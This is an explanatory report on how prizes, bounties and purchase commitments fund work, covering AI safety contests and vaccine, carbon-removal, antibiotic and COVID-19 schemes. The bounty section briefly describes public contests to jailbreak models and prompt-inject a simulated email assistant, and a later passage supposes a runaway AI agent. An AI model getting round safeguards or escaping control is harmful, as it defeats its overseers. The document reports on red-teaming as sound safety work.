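Open Philanthropy said it did not want this effort to go to waste, but it ran a new contest with less money, different judges and different criteria. The contest opened in March 2023 and gave six awards totaling $225,000. According to Coefficient Giving's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, the two first prizes went to an essay arguing that financial markets are not pricing in transformative AI within 30 years, and to a critique of using human evolution to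 predict a sudden loss of control over AI. Open Philanthropy also gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for a separate forecasting tournament.

The collapse also affected the Inverse Scaling Prize, because the Future Fund had promised its prize money. Open Philanthropy again provided a grant, this time of $49,500. The grant could be small because the judges had awarded only $55,000 of a possible $250,000. If they had awarded the full amount, a new sponsor would have had to provide about five times as much.

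Entrants were fortunate that another funder cared about the same questions. But an essay written to persuade one panel may not suit another, and no entrant could still win $1.5 million. Entrants would have been much better off if the prize money had been held in a separate, protected account.

### Bounties for reported failures

A bounty pays people who find faults in an existing system. Individual payments are usually small, but companies keep offering bounties because each new model needs testing.

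Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests to make AI models fail, paid $40,000 in one of them. For each model, it divided $3,000 among the people who had made it fail. Three of the models had 1,723, 1,312 and 1,331 recorded failures, which works out to about $2 per failure. Other payments rewarded speed or overall rank, and 50 people received $100 for scoring for the first time.

Microsoft offered $10,000 in a contest on prompt injection against a simulated email assistant, and 839 people took part. OpenAI offered $500,000 for previously unknown faults in gpt-oss, a model it released in 2025, and received more than 600 submissions, according to ndurner's *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to break a new safeguard. Four of the 339 participants succeeded, and they shared $55,000.

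These schemes avoid several problems of larger prizes. The company can usually reproduce a reported failure, and a participant can stop after an hour without losing much. But the company can collect a long list of failures without learning how to prevent them. The number of reports also depends on how many people take part and which failures count as separate under the rules, so it is a poor measure of a model's safety.

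| Scheme | Money | Entries and results |
|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, 2017–2018 | $60,000 paid | 99 entries, 17 awards |
| Eliciting latent knowledge, 2022 | $274,000 paid | 197 proposals, 56 awards, none at the top level |
| Inverse Scaling Prize, 2022 | $250,000 offered, $55,000 paid | 99 entries, 11 third prizes |
| AI Alignment Awards, 2022–2023 | $100,000 offered | About 120 entries, 12 awards |
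| Future Fund AI prize, 2022 | Up to $1.5 million per award offered, nothing paid | Sponsor failed before the deadline |
| Open Philanthropy's replacement, 2023 | $225,000 paid | 6 awards |
| SafeBench, 2024–2025 | $250,000 paid | 8 awards |
| AI Cyber Challenge, 2023–2025 | $29.5 million offered | 7 finalists, 54 of 70 planted flaws found |
| Jane Street, 2026 | $50,000 offered | 1 of 3 main models solved, by 3 people |
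| FLF, 2026 | Over $200,000 awarded | Awards of $5,000 to $50,000 planned |
| Microsoft prompt injection contest | $10,000 offered | 839 participants |
| Gray Swan contest | $40,000 paid | 4,366 failures recorded on three models |
| OpenAI gpt-oss contest, 2025 | $500,000 offered | Over 600 submissions |
| Anthropic safeguard test, 2025 | $55,000 paid | 339 participants, 4 successful |

### Whether the winners were new to the field

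The contests reached some newcomers, but many winners already worked on AI safety. After the last round of the AI Alignment Prize, one commenter looked for winners with a full-time project in another subject and found none. Turner replied that he was an exception, because during the third round he had been studying and doing research on the design of molecules and had worked on alignment for 5 to 10 hours a week in his spare time. One of his winning ideas took him about 13 hours to develop and write up.

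The winners of the ELK contest were similarly mixed. They included researchers from DeepMind and others who already worked on AI risk, but also Sam Marks, a doctoral student in mathematics who received the largest award in the first round, and Adam Jermyn, an astrophysicist. Marks and Jermyn both later became researchers at Anthropic. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI when he won, later joined ARC, which fits the contest's recruiting purpose.

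Karnofsky's entry also suggests that people without technical training could make progress on the problem. He had never written code for a neural network, yet ARC would have given him $15,000 if he had not been on its board. He was far from a typical outsider, though, since he ran Open Philanthropy and had followed the subject for years.

Contests on concrete faults may reach engineers more easily. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) quotes a prizewinner who trained language models for a living and credited the contest with making him reconsider how much safety matters. A quotation in a company's own announcement is weak evidence, but people who build models are a valuable group to reach.

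### Whether the work would have happened anyway

Kosoy provides the best evidence that a prize produced something new. She usually dislikes publishing work without substantial theorems, and she thought she would probably not have written her winning essay without the prize, or would have written it much later. Turner's case suggests the opposite, because he had first developed his idea for a job or study application and then used it for a statistics project.

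Others in the discussion had lost interest because the awards seemed to go to researchers who would have done the work anyway. One was discouraged that the winning entries looked more polished than anything he could produce. The organiser who replied was persuaded that beginners need small, gradual rewards more than a contest for the best work. Another commenter proposed subtracting from each prize any salary or grant the winner had already received for the same work, which would leave more money for people without support.

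SafeBench also rewarded work that was already public. Cybench and AgentDojo came out in 2024, months before the contest's deadline. The researchers may have known about the prize when they started, but good tests also bring academic recognition, and research groups produce many of them without prizes.

One participant in the 2019 discussion defended paying established researchers. If a few people produce most of the valuable research, he argued, they will naturally win at first. Others will spend months learning the skills only once they expect regular prizes, and that expectation could take more than a year to develop. He therefore wanted sponsors to promise to continue the awards for a substantial time, though he accepted that this would be expensive.

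It is reasonable to criticize the AI Alignment Prize for never promising more than the next round, because someone who needed a year to prepare had no assurance that a prize would still exist. But the fall from 40 entries to 10 doesn't show that a longer commitment would have helped, and a sponsor would have to keep paying for more than a year to find out. The sponsor could limit the cost by promising three annual rounds but keeping the right to withhold awards from weak entries.

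### Whether the sums were a fair test

Austin Chen of Manifund, commenting on Delaney's article, thinks the amount of prize money matters much less than finding entrants and helping them take part. Chen has become less enthusiastic about essay prizes since the time of the Future Fund, and he was unimpressed by the results of Open Philanthropy's well-paid contests for criticism and new causes. But he values prizes as a way to discover people. He recalls that after his earlier company, Manifold, ran an essay contest with the newsletter ChinaTalk, ChinaTalk hired the winner as an editor.

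The AI safety contests partly support his view. The AI Alignment Prize attracted about 40 entries when it planned to pay $5,000. The Inverse Scaling Prize offered 50 times as much and received 50 entries in its first round, although each took more work to prepare. ARC's contest had the most entries of the three and did the most to help people enter. However, it also paid the highest share of entrants, awarding money to 28% of proposals, which may explain the response equally well.

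These contests paid little per entry, averaging about $600 for the AI Alignment Prize, $560 for the Inverse Scaling Prize and $1,390 for ELK. At $50 an hour, those averages cover roughly 12, 11 and 28 hours of work. One participant in the 2019 discussion had not entered because he expected a winning entry to take him a month, or $8,000 of work at the same rate. For work of that length, the prizes relied almost entirely on entrants' interest and desire for reputation.

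The organisers disagreed with some of their readers about whether more money would have helped. One organiser expected that multiplying the prizes by ten would mostly attract bad entries, while a reader thought nobody had yet tried large sums properly. ARC's ELK contest is some evidence against the organiser's fear, since ARC offered up to $50,000 and was pleasantly surprised by the entries. But the field had also grown by 2022, and the Future Fund's collapse prevented a test with much larger awards.

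DARPA spent enough on the AI Cyber Challenge to pay for engineering teams, and it got working tools. But it paid most of the money before the final, and it could count the planted flaws that each system found and repaired. Judges of an equally large prize for alignment theory would have nothing similar to count, so the challenge is a better model for security tools and hardware than for the open-ended problems in most of the smaller contests.

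## Writing a purchase guarantee: the pneumococcal vaccine scheme

Most prizes for AI safety have paid for ideas, tests and software. A funder that wants a product in large numbers has to settle the specification, price and quantity before a manufacturer will build a factory. The best-documented agreement of this kind is the advance market commitment (AMC) for pneumococcal vaccine. Italy, Canada, Russia, Norway, the United Kingdom and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to it in 2007.

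Pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis, was killing about half a million young children a year. An infant vaccine had been available in rich countries since 2000, but it covered only seven strains and left out some of the most important ones in Africa and South-East Asia. When the donors chose the disease in 2006, GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) and Wyeth, which Pfizer later bought, already had broader vaccines in advanced development. Nobody knew whether the companies would build enough capacity to supply poor countries as well.

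The economist Michael Kremer had proposed AMCs in 2000 for a harder task, encouraging research on vaccines for diseases such as malaria. The donors preferred a product that promised a quicker "win", according to *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2019). All three economists helped design the scheme, so their accounts of it are well informed but not independent.

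### The clauses of the contract

Gavi, an alliance that pays for vaccines in poor countries, ran the scheme. The UN children's agency, UNICEF, invited offers from manufacturers and signed the contracts.

The product specification listed minimum requirements, including the strains a vaccine had to cover. The World Health Organization (WHO) checked a vaccine's quality, and an independent committee then decided whether it qualified for the money. Dalberg's *The Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2013), an evaluation for Gavi, reports that health experts and companies said the specification was about right. It still caused one delay, because GSK supplied its vaccine in two-dose vials without preservative, which clinics had little experience of handling. The committee at first approved the vaccine only for Kenya, and other countries had to wait until 2011 for the results of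 a trial there.

A supplier had to sell the vaccine for no more than $3.50 a dose for ten years. This ceiling set the tail price, the amount a supplier received once its subsidy ran out. The AMC fund paid another $3.50 on early doses, so the supplier received $7.00 for each.

The supply commitment determined how much of the fund each supplier could claim. Gavi expected poor countries to need 200 million doses a year, so a supplier that promised *X* million doses a year received a share of *X*/200. The number of subsidised doses was therefore

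($1,500 million × *X*/200) / $3.50 ≈ 2.14*X* million

or about 21% of the 10*X* million doses that the supplier would deliver over ten years. Spread over all of them, the subsidy comes to $0.75 a dose. In its first contract GSK promised 30 million doses a year and received 15% of the fund, or $225 million. If it had sold all 300 million doses at the original price, it would have earned $1.275 billion.

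Without a supply commitment, a lone supplier could build a small factory and still collect the whole subsidy, only more slowly. At $3.50 a dose, a factory making 10 million doses a year would collect $225 million in about six years, and one making 30 million would collect it in about two. Under the actual contract, a supplier could get more money only by promising more doses each year.

The buyers promised much less in return. They had to buy 20%, 15% and 10% of the annual quantity in the first three years, or 13.5 million of the 300 million doses in a ten-year contract for 30 million a year. Dalberg estimated that the guarantee covered 6% of the contracts' value, and both companies said it was too small to affect their decisions. A larger guarantee in 2013 had more effect. Gavi guaranteed payment of the tail price for 80% of the doses that Pfizer had contracted to supply from 2013 to 2015.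 Pfizer, which won a new contract at the same time, cut the price of its remaining doses to $3.40 and then to $3.30.

The donors also signed legally binding agreements. The World Bank collected their payments and put the pledges on its own balance sheet, so the suppliers did not have to trust six donors. Three of the four manufacturers that Dalberg interviewed considered this essential, though they would have preferred firm orders. The backing covered only the $1.5 billion. Gavi had to fund the tail price from future donations, and suppliers could not be sure that its 2011 fundraising would succeed.

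Finally, the scheme had an end date. Suppliers could win a share of the fund until 2020, but because each contract lasts ten years, the price ceiling continues after the subsidy has gone. Gavi's *1st supply agreements* gives the terms of all the contracts:

| Signed | Supplier | Doses a year | Tail price when signed | Share of the fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | GSK | 30 million | $3.50 | $225 million |
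| 2010 | Pfizer | 30 million | $3.50 | $225 million |
| 2011 | GSK | 18 million | $3.50 | $135 million |
| 2011 | Pfizer | 18 million | $3.50 | $135 million |
| 2013 | GSK | 24 million | $3.40 | $180 million |
| 2013 | Pfizer | 26 million | $3.40 | $195 million |
| 2018 | Pfizer | 19 million | $2.95 | $142.5 million |
| 2020 | Serum Institute of India | 10 million | $2.00 | $75 million |

These contracts used $1.3125 billion of the fund.

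### One dose through the payments

Suppose Pfizer sells a dose to a poor country that pays the standard copayment of $0.20. If the dose is among the first 21%, the AMC fund pays $3.50 and Gavi pays the rest of the tail price. The World Bank passes the fund's share to Gavi, which adds its own share and sends the total to UNICEF to pay Pfizer. The fund pays nothing on later doses.

| Who pays | Early dose | Later dose, original price | Later dose, 2019 price |
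|---|---|---|---|
| Country | $0.20 | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Gavi | $3.30 | $3.30 | $2.70 |
| AMC fund | $3.50 | $0 | $0 |
| Pfizer receives | $7.00 | $3.50 | $2.90 |

Gavi paid for most of the vaccine, and the $1.5 billion fund supplemented its spending. The *Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines Annual Report* for 2019 shows that Gavi sent UNICEF $448 million that year, only $74 million of it from the AMC fund. At the original tail price, the 2 billion doses the donors had in mind would have cost $7 billion on top of the subsidy. A sponsor that copies the scheme has to know who will pay the tail price, because a supplier will not build a factory for the subsidy alone.

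### Why the scheme paid per dose

Under the AMC, a supplier earned nothing until a country decided to order the vaccine and pay its copayment. A vaccine can meet every written requirement and still be of little use, perhaps because clinics find it hard to store or parents distrust it. Kremer and colleagues call the copayment "a sort of 'kill switch'" for such products. If the donors had instead offered $1.5 billion to the first company whose vaccine met the specification, they would have owed the money even if no country wanted the vaccine.

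It matters most for products that still need most of their research, because the sponsor has to write the specification years before anyone can try the product. The need may also disappear in the meantime. If scientists wiped out the mosquitoes that carry malaria, for example, even an excellent malaria vaccine would be useless. Countries would not order it, so the donors would keep their money, whereas they would still have to pay a prize for the same vaccine.

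However, a copayment of $0.20 is a weak test. A country that pays it shows only that the vaccine is worth at least $0.20 plus the effort of delivering it, not that it is worth $7.00. *Research Synthesis* (Navarro, 2019), a review of the literature on AMCs, also cites the philosopher Jorn Sonderholm's objection that governments might choose a medically inferior vaccine for cultural reasons, and the fund would have to subsidise it.

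The copayment can also keep out a product that people need. India did not adopt the vaccine until 2017, and then only in five states. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, calculate that dropping the copayment would have been worthwhile if it raised the number of children immunised by 4.8%, even if the donors' money could have done a lot of good elsewhere. Full adoption by India would have raised the number by about 53%, so a 9% chance of persuading India would have been enough. They do not show that the copayment caused India's delay. But everyone already knew that the vaccine was useful, so there was little need for a copayment to test this, and they conclude that a lower one might have improved the scheme. They would still keep a small copayment for a product that is far from being developed.

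### Results

By the end of 2019, 60 of the 73 eligible countries had introduced the vaccine. UNICEF bought 7 million doses through the scheme in 2010 and 161 million in 2019. Purchases then fell to 139 million in 2020, according to Precision Vaccinations (2021). Gavi estimates that more than 184 million children had received the vaccine by the end of 2018, when it reached 48% of infants in the eligible countries.

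The lowest tail price fell from $3.50 to $2.00 a dose over the decade. Kremer and colleagues report that poorer countries in the Americas, which bought outside the scheme, paid at least $12 a dose, and that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention paid $137.

The vaccine also spread unusually fast. Boston Consulting Group's *The Advance Market Commitment Pilot for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2015), another evaluation for Gavi, found that the two new vaccines became available in Gavi's countries one year after rich countries got them. The older seven-strain vaccine had taken nine years. In the first six years, 53 of Gavi's countries introduced the new vaccines, compared with 19 each for the vaccines against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea, and Hib, another cause of meningitis.

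### Lives saved by the vaccine and by the AMC

Gavi and the scheme's designers both credit the vaccines with saving about 700,000 lives. The figure is an estimate of the deaths that vaccination would prevent by 2020. It would measure the effect of the AMC only if no child would have received the vaccines without the AMC.

Kremer and colleagues accept that nobody knows when poor countries would have got the vaccines otherwise, or at what price. As a substitute they use the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without an AMC. For each year after a vaccine's introduction, they divide its coverage in Gavi's countries by its coverage worldwide. The pneumococcal vaccine caught up with the world average almost five years sooner. They turn the gap into a number of children with the formula

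extra children = Σ (*P*ɢ/*P*ᴡ − *R*ɢ/*R*ᴡ) · *P*ᴡ · *N*

where *P* is coverage with the pneumococcal vaccine, *R* is coverage with the rotavirus vaccine, G stands for Gavi's countries, W for the world, and *N* is the number of infants in Gavi's countries that year. The total is 67 million children. At three doses each and 0.063 years of healthy life saved per dose, they would have lost over 12 million years of healthy life.

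If the AMC caused the whole gap, it accounts for between a third and a half of the children immunised by 2018, depending on whether we use Gavi's count or the designers' lower one, and the same share of 700,000 lives would be roughly 250,000 to 330,000. But the AMC probably did not cause the whole gap. Boston Consulting Group points out that earlier programmes had already made governments aware of the disease, that the WHO had strongly recommended the vaccine, and that Gavi spent more of its own money on it than the AMC fund did. According to Gavi's summary of the final evaluation, it is plausible that demand would have been high anyway.

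Three outside reviewers have publicly assessed the designers' paper. Joel Tan tried other vaccines in place of rotavirus and found that their coverage was even lower, so the designers had not picked an especially flattering comparison. He suspected that the paper somewhat overstated the health benefits, because it relied on an old estimate of the harm from pneumococcus, and that harm had been declining in poor countries for two decades before the AMC. The designers replied that their estimate of the benefits would be too low if the AMC had also sped up the vaccine's development, but Gavi's evaluations found no sign that it had. Another reviewer, Dan Tortorice, wanted more work with different comparisons, and the designers agreed that readers should treat their figures with caution.

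Comparing the pneumococcal vaccine with more vaccines would not solve the main problem, because each differs from it in more ways than the lack of an AMC. Even so, the scheme could be worthwhile if it caused only a small part of the gap. The whole fund plus the tail price of the extra doses comes to about $2.2 billion, or roughly $180 per year of healthy life if the AMC caused the whole gap. If it caused only a tenth, the cost rises to about $1,300 per year of healthy life. That still meets the WHO's standard for a highly cost-effective programme, which was $1,638 for these countries in 2009, though donors with a much cheaper way to save lives should have used it first.

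### Money for vaccines that were almost ready

The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières makes the fullest case against the scheme in *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC) for Pneumococcal Conjugate* (2020). It objects that $1.238 billion, or 82% of the fund, went to Pfizer and GSK, whose vaccines would have existed anyway. The charity argues that poor countries lacked the vaccine because of its price, and that more research would not have changed that.

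The designers largely agree about the research but reply that the obstacle was a lack of factory capacity. They argue that a company that fears hold-up by aid agencies will build too small a factory. The evidence mostly favours them. Boston Consulting Group concluded that both companies expanded further in response to the AMC, although some of the expansion was already under way. GSK seems to have begun planning a large plant in Singapore before anyone discussed the scheme. MSF itself credits the AMC with increasing supply.

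### Whether the price was too high

MSF also argues that the designers knew too little about the companies' costs and set the price ceiling too high. Dalberg's estimates partly support this. Dalberg judged that a manufacturer needed a return of 10% to 20% a year to take part, and in most of its scenarios the companies earned that or more. A company with low costs could have earned enough from the $3.50 tail price without any subsidy, if it sold 750 million doses. One with high costs would have needed at least $4.00 a dose and a cheap factory. The donors wanted both companies to supply the vaccine under a single price ceiling, so they had to offer enough for the one with higher costs, which meant overpaying the other.

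The designers' main reply is that underpaying would have been a worse mistake. They compare the actual price with a ceiling of $2.00. The lower price saves $1.50 a dose, which the donors can spend on other health programmes, but the companies may refuse to take part. If another programme can save a year of healthy life for *c* dollars, the lower price is better only when the chance of refusal is below

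1.50 / (0.063*c* − 3.55)

Here 0.063 is the number of healthy years a dose saves, and $3.55 is what the donors would pay per dose at the lower price, including the average subsidy and $1.00 for delivery, minus the copayment. The chance of refusal has to be below 1.5% if *c* is $1,638, or below 25% if *c* is $150.

The argument is sound for a single final offer, but the calculation assumes that after a refusal no child in these countries ever gets the vaccine. If the companies had rejected an offer, the donors could have raised it, with a delay of perhaps a year. Many children would have died in that year, but far fewer than the calculation assumes, so it overstates the danger of starting with a low offer. Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one of the companies would probably have accepted less, since both took part even though one probably had much higher costs, and both continued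 after prices fell.

The case for paying generously also depends on the product's value. Donors knew how many lives a dose of this vaccine would save, and the benefit was worth many times the price. A sponsor that is unsure whether a safety device will prevent any harm has less reason to overpay for it.

### The late third supplier

The donors expected competition to bring the price down, so in each of the early rounds UNICEF bought less than its forecasts called for and reserved money for new suppliers. The first new supplier, Serum Institute of India, arrived ten years after GSK and Pfizer had signed. It got WHO approval in December 2019 and a contract the following June, for 5% of the fund. Its price of $2.00 was over 30% below the previous lowest, which suggests that the donors were right to expect competition to lower the price, though it took longer than they expected. Gavi's final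 evaluation calls the scheme "relatively ineffective at driving price competition" and attributes this to the design of the subsidy as well as the delay.

Keeping the money back limited supply. Boston Consulting Group found that GSK and Pfizer expanded capacity less than they might have, because they built only for the doses under contract. MSF cites shortages of up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014, which delayed the vaccine in 23 countries and left an estimated 26 million children without access to it.

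The designers accept that awarding the whole fund sooner could have produced greater health benefits so far. They think the reserve may have helped attract Serum, whose main value will be increasing competition outside Gavi's countries and after the AMC ends. Serum also received grants from the Gates Foundation, so it is hard to know how much the reserve mattered.

Inaccurate forecasts caused problems. MSF blames the early shortages on estimates that were too low, while according to the final evaluation, Gavi's forecasts were generally too high and made manufacturers less confident. Purchases never reached the 200 million doses a year on which the contracts were based, peaking at 164 million in 2016. Gavi could at least base its forecasts on the number of births, whereas a sponsor of chip monitors would have to guess how many governments will require them.

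### A test of factories more than of research

The pneumococcal vaccines were already late in development, so the AMC could do little to advance their research. The two vaccines became available on the schedule their makers had expected before the scheme existed. Boston Consulting Group found that the AMC also had "very little influence" on research by other companies, because those with earlier-stage vaccines ran into technical and regulatory problems that a promise of future sales could not solve. The AMC did encourage the existing suppliers to develop four-dose vials, which are cheaper and easier to keep cold. The prospect of a large market in poor countries probably also persuaded some companies to continue developing their vaccines.

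This does not prove that AMCs fail to stimulate research, because nobody designed this one mainly to do so. The working group that developed Kremer's idea estimated in 2005 that matching what companies expect to earn from a new medicine for rich countries would take about $3 billion per disease. The donors offered half of that for vaccines whose research was nearly finished. They also divided the money among several suppliers, which makes sense when the aim is a reliable supply. But Kremer and colleagues warn that when a product still needs to be invented, reserving money for later entrants weakens the incentive to be first.

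The designers argue that an AMC for a distant product might do more good overall. They think it would have more trouble winning political support, because companies with nearly finished products lobby harder and politicians want results while still in office. David Manheim, another of the outside reviewers, strongly supports AMCs for known diseases but expects them to be less useful for new ones and for products far from ready. Neither side can cite a large trial. Navarro lists the effect of AMCs on early or late research among the questions that still need study.

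The vaccine scheme is therefore a good guide for a funder that wants thousands of copies of a safety device that already works in the laboratory. But most of the hardware Delaney would like to buy, such as a chip monitor that a hostile government cannot defeat, still has to be invented, and the scheme provides almost no evidence that a promise to buy it would lead anyone to invent it.

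## Purchase commitments for carbon removal, antibiotics, COVID-19 vaccines and AI chips

The pneumococcal scheme paid per dose for a product that regulators could test and that poor countries needed every year. Other products don't fit this pattern, so buyers have adapted their commitments to each one. It is hard to measure how much carbon dioxide crushed rock has absorbed from the air, hospitals try to avoid using new antibiotics, and in a pandemic a government cannot wait for one vaccine to fail before ordering another. The British government has also promised to buy AI chips from young companies, which tests purchase commitments in the AI industry, though not for safety.

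### Carbon removal

Frontier is a group of companies that buys carbon removal, which means taking carbon dioxide out of the air and storing it for centuries or longer. Stripe, Google's parent company Alphabet, Shopify, Meta and McKinsey set it up in 2022 with $925 million to spend by 2030. Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026) puts the total at $1.8 billion and lists Anthropic among the buyers.

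The vaccine donors offered every manufacturer the same subsidy under the same price ceiling, whereas Frontier chooses its suppliers and agrees a price with each one. A young company with laboratory results can sell a small quantity through a prepurchase, which is close to a grant because Frontier pays in advance, knowing that the removal may never happen. A company ready to build a large plant can get an offtake agreement, a purchase guarantee that Frontier describes as a legally binding contract to buy removal at an agreed price "if and when delivered". Choosing suppliers takes a lot of expert work (Frontier has examined more than 500 companies), so a funder that copied this design would still need people with the skills of a grantmaker.

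Buyers of carbon removal, unlike buyers of vaccines, receive nothing they can inspect, and some removal methods are easier to measure than others. A direct air capture plant, which uses machines to filter carbon dioxide out of the air, can meter the gas it pumps underground. A company that spreads crushed rock on farmland has to estimate the effect from soil samples, and one that adds alkaline minerals to seawater needs a computer model of the ocean. Frontier asks even its earliest suppliers for a plan to measure removal and reduce the uncertainty. Independent registries then check suppliers' data against published rules for each method. No registry covered permanent carbon removal in 2022, but registries have since verified deliveries by all the major methods.

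By October 2026 Frontier had contracts for 1,835,427 tonnes of carbon removal, worth $679 million, according to Frontier's *Progress*. Suppliers had delivered 91,837 tonnes, or 5%. They delivered about 23,000 tonnes in 2025, roughly double the previous year's total, and are forecast to deliver more than 50,000 in 2026.

Part of the gap between sales and deliveries exists because some deliveries are not due yet. NULIFE, a Canadian company that turns biological waste into oil and stores it in salt caverns, has until 2030 to remove the 122,000 tonnes it sold in December 2025. Frontier's *Annual update 2025* reports that suppliers began building plants that year with a combined capacity of 1.4 million tonnes a year. If all the plants worked as planned, they could in principle fill the remaining contracts in under two years.

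Some of the removal will probably never happen, as Frontier warns. By October 2026, the contracted tonnage and value had both fallen from the 1,886,898 tonnes and over $713 million that ESG Dive reported in December 2025. Frontier does not explain the drop on its dashboard, but cancelled contracts are a likely cause. When a supplier with an offtake agreement fails, the buyers keep their money but lose time.

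Prices are still high, with the contracts averaging about $370 a tonne. The $44.2 million that Frontier (2025) announced for NULIFE works out at $362 a tonne. Figures in Ocean News' *Frontier Signs Deal with Planetary to Advance Ocean Alkalinity Enhancement* imply $272 for Planetary, which treats seawater. The contracts Frontier has added since November 2025 average about $415, so there is no sign yet of a general fall, although the mix of methods changes from year to year.

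Frontier expects costs of $60 to $300 a tonne at very large scale, depending on the method, but such forecasts change. In August 2025, Frontier (2025) put the future price of ocean treatment at $50 to $160 a tonne, and by June 2026 its range was $70 to $200. With costs this uncertain, a single price fixed ten years ahead would probably have been too low for some methods and too high for others.

Frontier's contribution to the industry's growth is hard to estimate. Its *Annual update 2024* reports that its members were the first customer for 26 of the 33 companies with prepurchases, and the first to sign an offtake with nine of 11 companies. That suggests Frontier reached companies early, but other buyers might have followed anyway. Frontier is also a small part of the market. According to *Reflecting on Progress*, Microsoft accounted for about 90% of all purchases in 2025. Frontier now looks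 for projects in places where government policy could pay for removal once its own contracts expire.

The small early purchase is the most useful part of this design for AI safety funders to copy. NULIFE had delivered more than half of a 2024 prepurchase before it won the large contract, which let Frontier test both the company and the way of measuring its work. A funder could buy a few security audits, pay a second team to repeat some of them, and sign a long contract only if the two teams find much the same weaknesses.

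### Antibiotics held in reserve

Paying by quantity makes sense for carbon removal because every extra tonne helps. But wide use of a new antibiotic gives bacteria more chances to become resistant, so hospitals save the drug for infections that older drugs cannot treat, and its maker sells very little. Achaogen, an American company, won approval for an antibiotic in June 2018 and filed for bankruptcy in April 2019. A price per dose also rewards the maker for encouraging the heavy use that doctors want to prevent.

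England's National Health Service (NHS) tried a fixed yearly fee instead, which did not depend on how many patients doctors treated. In July 2022 it began paying up to £10 million a year each for two antibiotics, cefiderocol from Shionogi and ceftazidime–avibactam from Pfizer. The contracts initially ran for three years, with an option to extend them to ten, and required the companies to keep the drugs available and support careful use.

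The fee was based on the value of having the drug available. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on the value of treatments, used models to estimate how many years of healthy life each drug would save in England over two decades. NICE counted the patients the drug would cure and also considered wider benefits, such as fewer infections passed to other people, safer surgery and insurance against an outbreak of resistant bacteria. If a drug saved 500 years of healthy life annually and the NHS valued each at £20,000, having the drug available would be worth £10 million a year, the most the NHS would pay in the trial scheme.

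This method took a long time and relied heavily on expert opinion. Trials of a new antibiotic usually show only that it works about as well as an older one, so they provide little evidence of its value once the older one stops working. The United Kingdom's permanent scheme, launched in 2024, is simpler. Assessors score each drug against a list of criteria, and the total score places it in one of four payment bands, from £5 million to £20 million a year.

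A fixed fee also gives the buyer less information about a product's value. In the pneumococcal scheme, a country's copayment showed that it wanted the vaccine enough to pay something. Low use of a reserve antibiotic could mean that hospitals are saving it as intended or that they don't need it, so the buyer has to rely on its own estimate of the drug's value.

There is little evidence on whether the English fee has led to more research. The first two drugs in the scheme were already approved, so it cannot have caused their development. The fee is also small for a global industry. Kevin Outterson, a law professor who led the antibiotic research fund CARB-X, estimated in 2021 that getting companies to bring a new antibiotic to market would take roughly $2 billion to $5 billion in worldwide payments over ten years. The maximum English fee over ten years is £100 million (about $130 million),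 or 3% to 7% of his estimate.

This may be a fair contribution from a country England's size, but it will not change companies' plans unless larger countries also pay. In the United States, the PASTEUR Act proposed subscriptions of $750 million to $3 billion per drug. Its sponsors first introduced it in 2020, and Congress let it lapse in that session and the next two.

Some AI safety services also need to be available even if they are rarely used. One example is a team that can track down and stop a runaway AI agent within hours. If it were paid per incident, it would go long periods without income. A funder could instead pay it a yearly fee and test its quality with unannounced drills, since real incidents would be too rare to show how good it is.

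### COVID-19 vaccines from several developers at once

The United States government had much more money and much less time in 2020. Its vaccine programme, Operation Warp Speed, made agreements with six developers or partnerships before anyone knew which vaccines would work. It chose two vaccines from each of three technologies, so that a scientific problem with one technology would not stop the whole programme. The three were messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines, which carry genetic instructions for making a piece of the virus; viral vector vaccines, which deliver such instructions inside a harmless virus; and protein vaccines, which contain the piece itself.

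| Developer | Technology | Main US agreements in 2020 | First US authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer and BioNTech | mRNA | $1.95 billion for 100 million doses | December 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | Up to $955 million for development, then $1.525 billion for 100 million doses | December 2020 |
| Johnson & Johnson | Viral vector | $456 million for development, then $1 billion for 100 million doses | February 2021 |
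| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | Up to $1.2 billion for development and 300 million doses | None |
| Novavax | Protein | $1.6 billion for development and 100 million doses | July 2022 |
| Sanofi and GSK | Protein | Up to $2.1 billion for development and 100 million doses | None |

Most of these agreements combined push and pull funding. The government helped pay for trials and paid factories to start production before the trials ended. It would have to throw the doses away if a vaccine failed, but vaccination could begin within days of authorisation.

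Pfizer took no money from the US government to develop its COVID-19 vaccine. The government owed it $1.95 billion only once regulators had authorised the vaccine and Pfizer had delivered the doses. Its partner BioNTech accepted up to €375 million from the German government, so public money also helped fund the vaccine's development.

Regulators authorised the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines a week apart, so a promise to buy seems to have been enough for a company as rich as Pfizer, which could finance large trials itself. But it is uncertain how much the promise mattered, because Pfizer had begun work months before it got the order and could expect many other governments to want the vaccine. Moderna had never brought a product to market and would have struggled to move as fast without money in advance.

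Ordering from several developers looks wasteful, since two successful vaccines might have been enough. A simple example shows why it was not. Suppose each attempt costs $2 billion, takes 10 months and has a 50% chance of success, independently of the others. A government that tries one vaccine at a time needs two attempts on average, so it can expect to spend $4 billion and wait 20 months. Suppose instead that it starts *n* attempts together, and starts *n* new ones if they all fail. On average it can then expect

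wait = 10 / (1 − 0.5ⁿ) months

cost = 2*n* / (1 − 0.5ⁿ) billion dollars

With six attempts, the wait falls to 10.2 months and the cost rises to $12.2 billion. The government pays an extra $8.2 billion to save almost 10 months, which is worthwhile if each month of delay costs more than about $0.8 billion. Losing 1% of American economic output in 2020 would have cost about $18 billion a month, not counting deaths.

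Each additional attempt saves less time than the one before. Going from one attempt to two saves 6.7 months for $1.3 billion. Going from five to six saves about five days for $1.9 billion, so the sixth pays for itself only if delay costs more than $11 billion a month. Delay during the pandemic probably cost more than that. The example also omits that more successful vaccines meant more factories supplying doses. But the formula overstates the value of a second vaccine based on the same technology.

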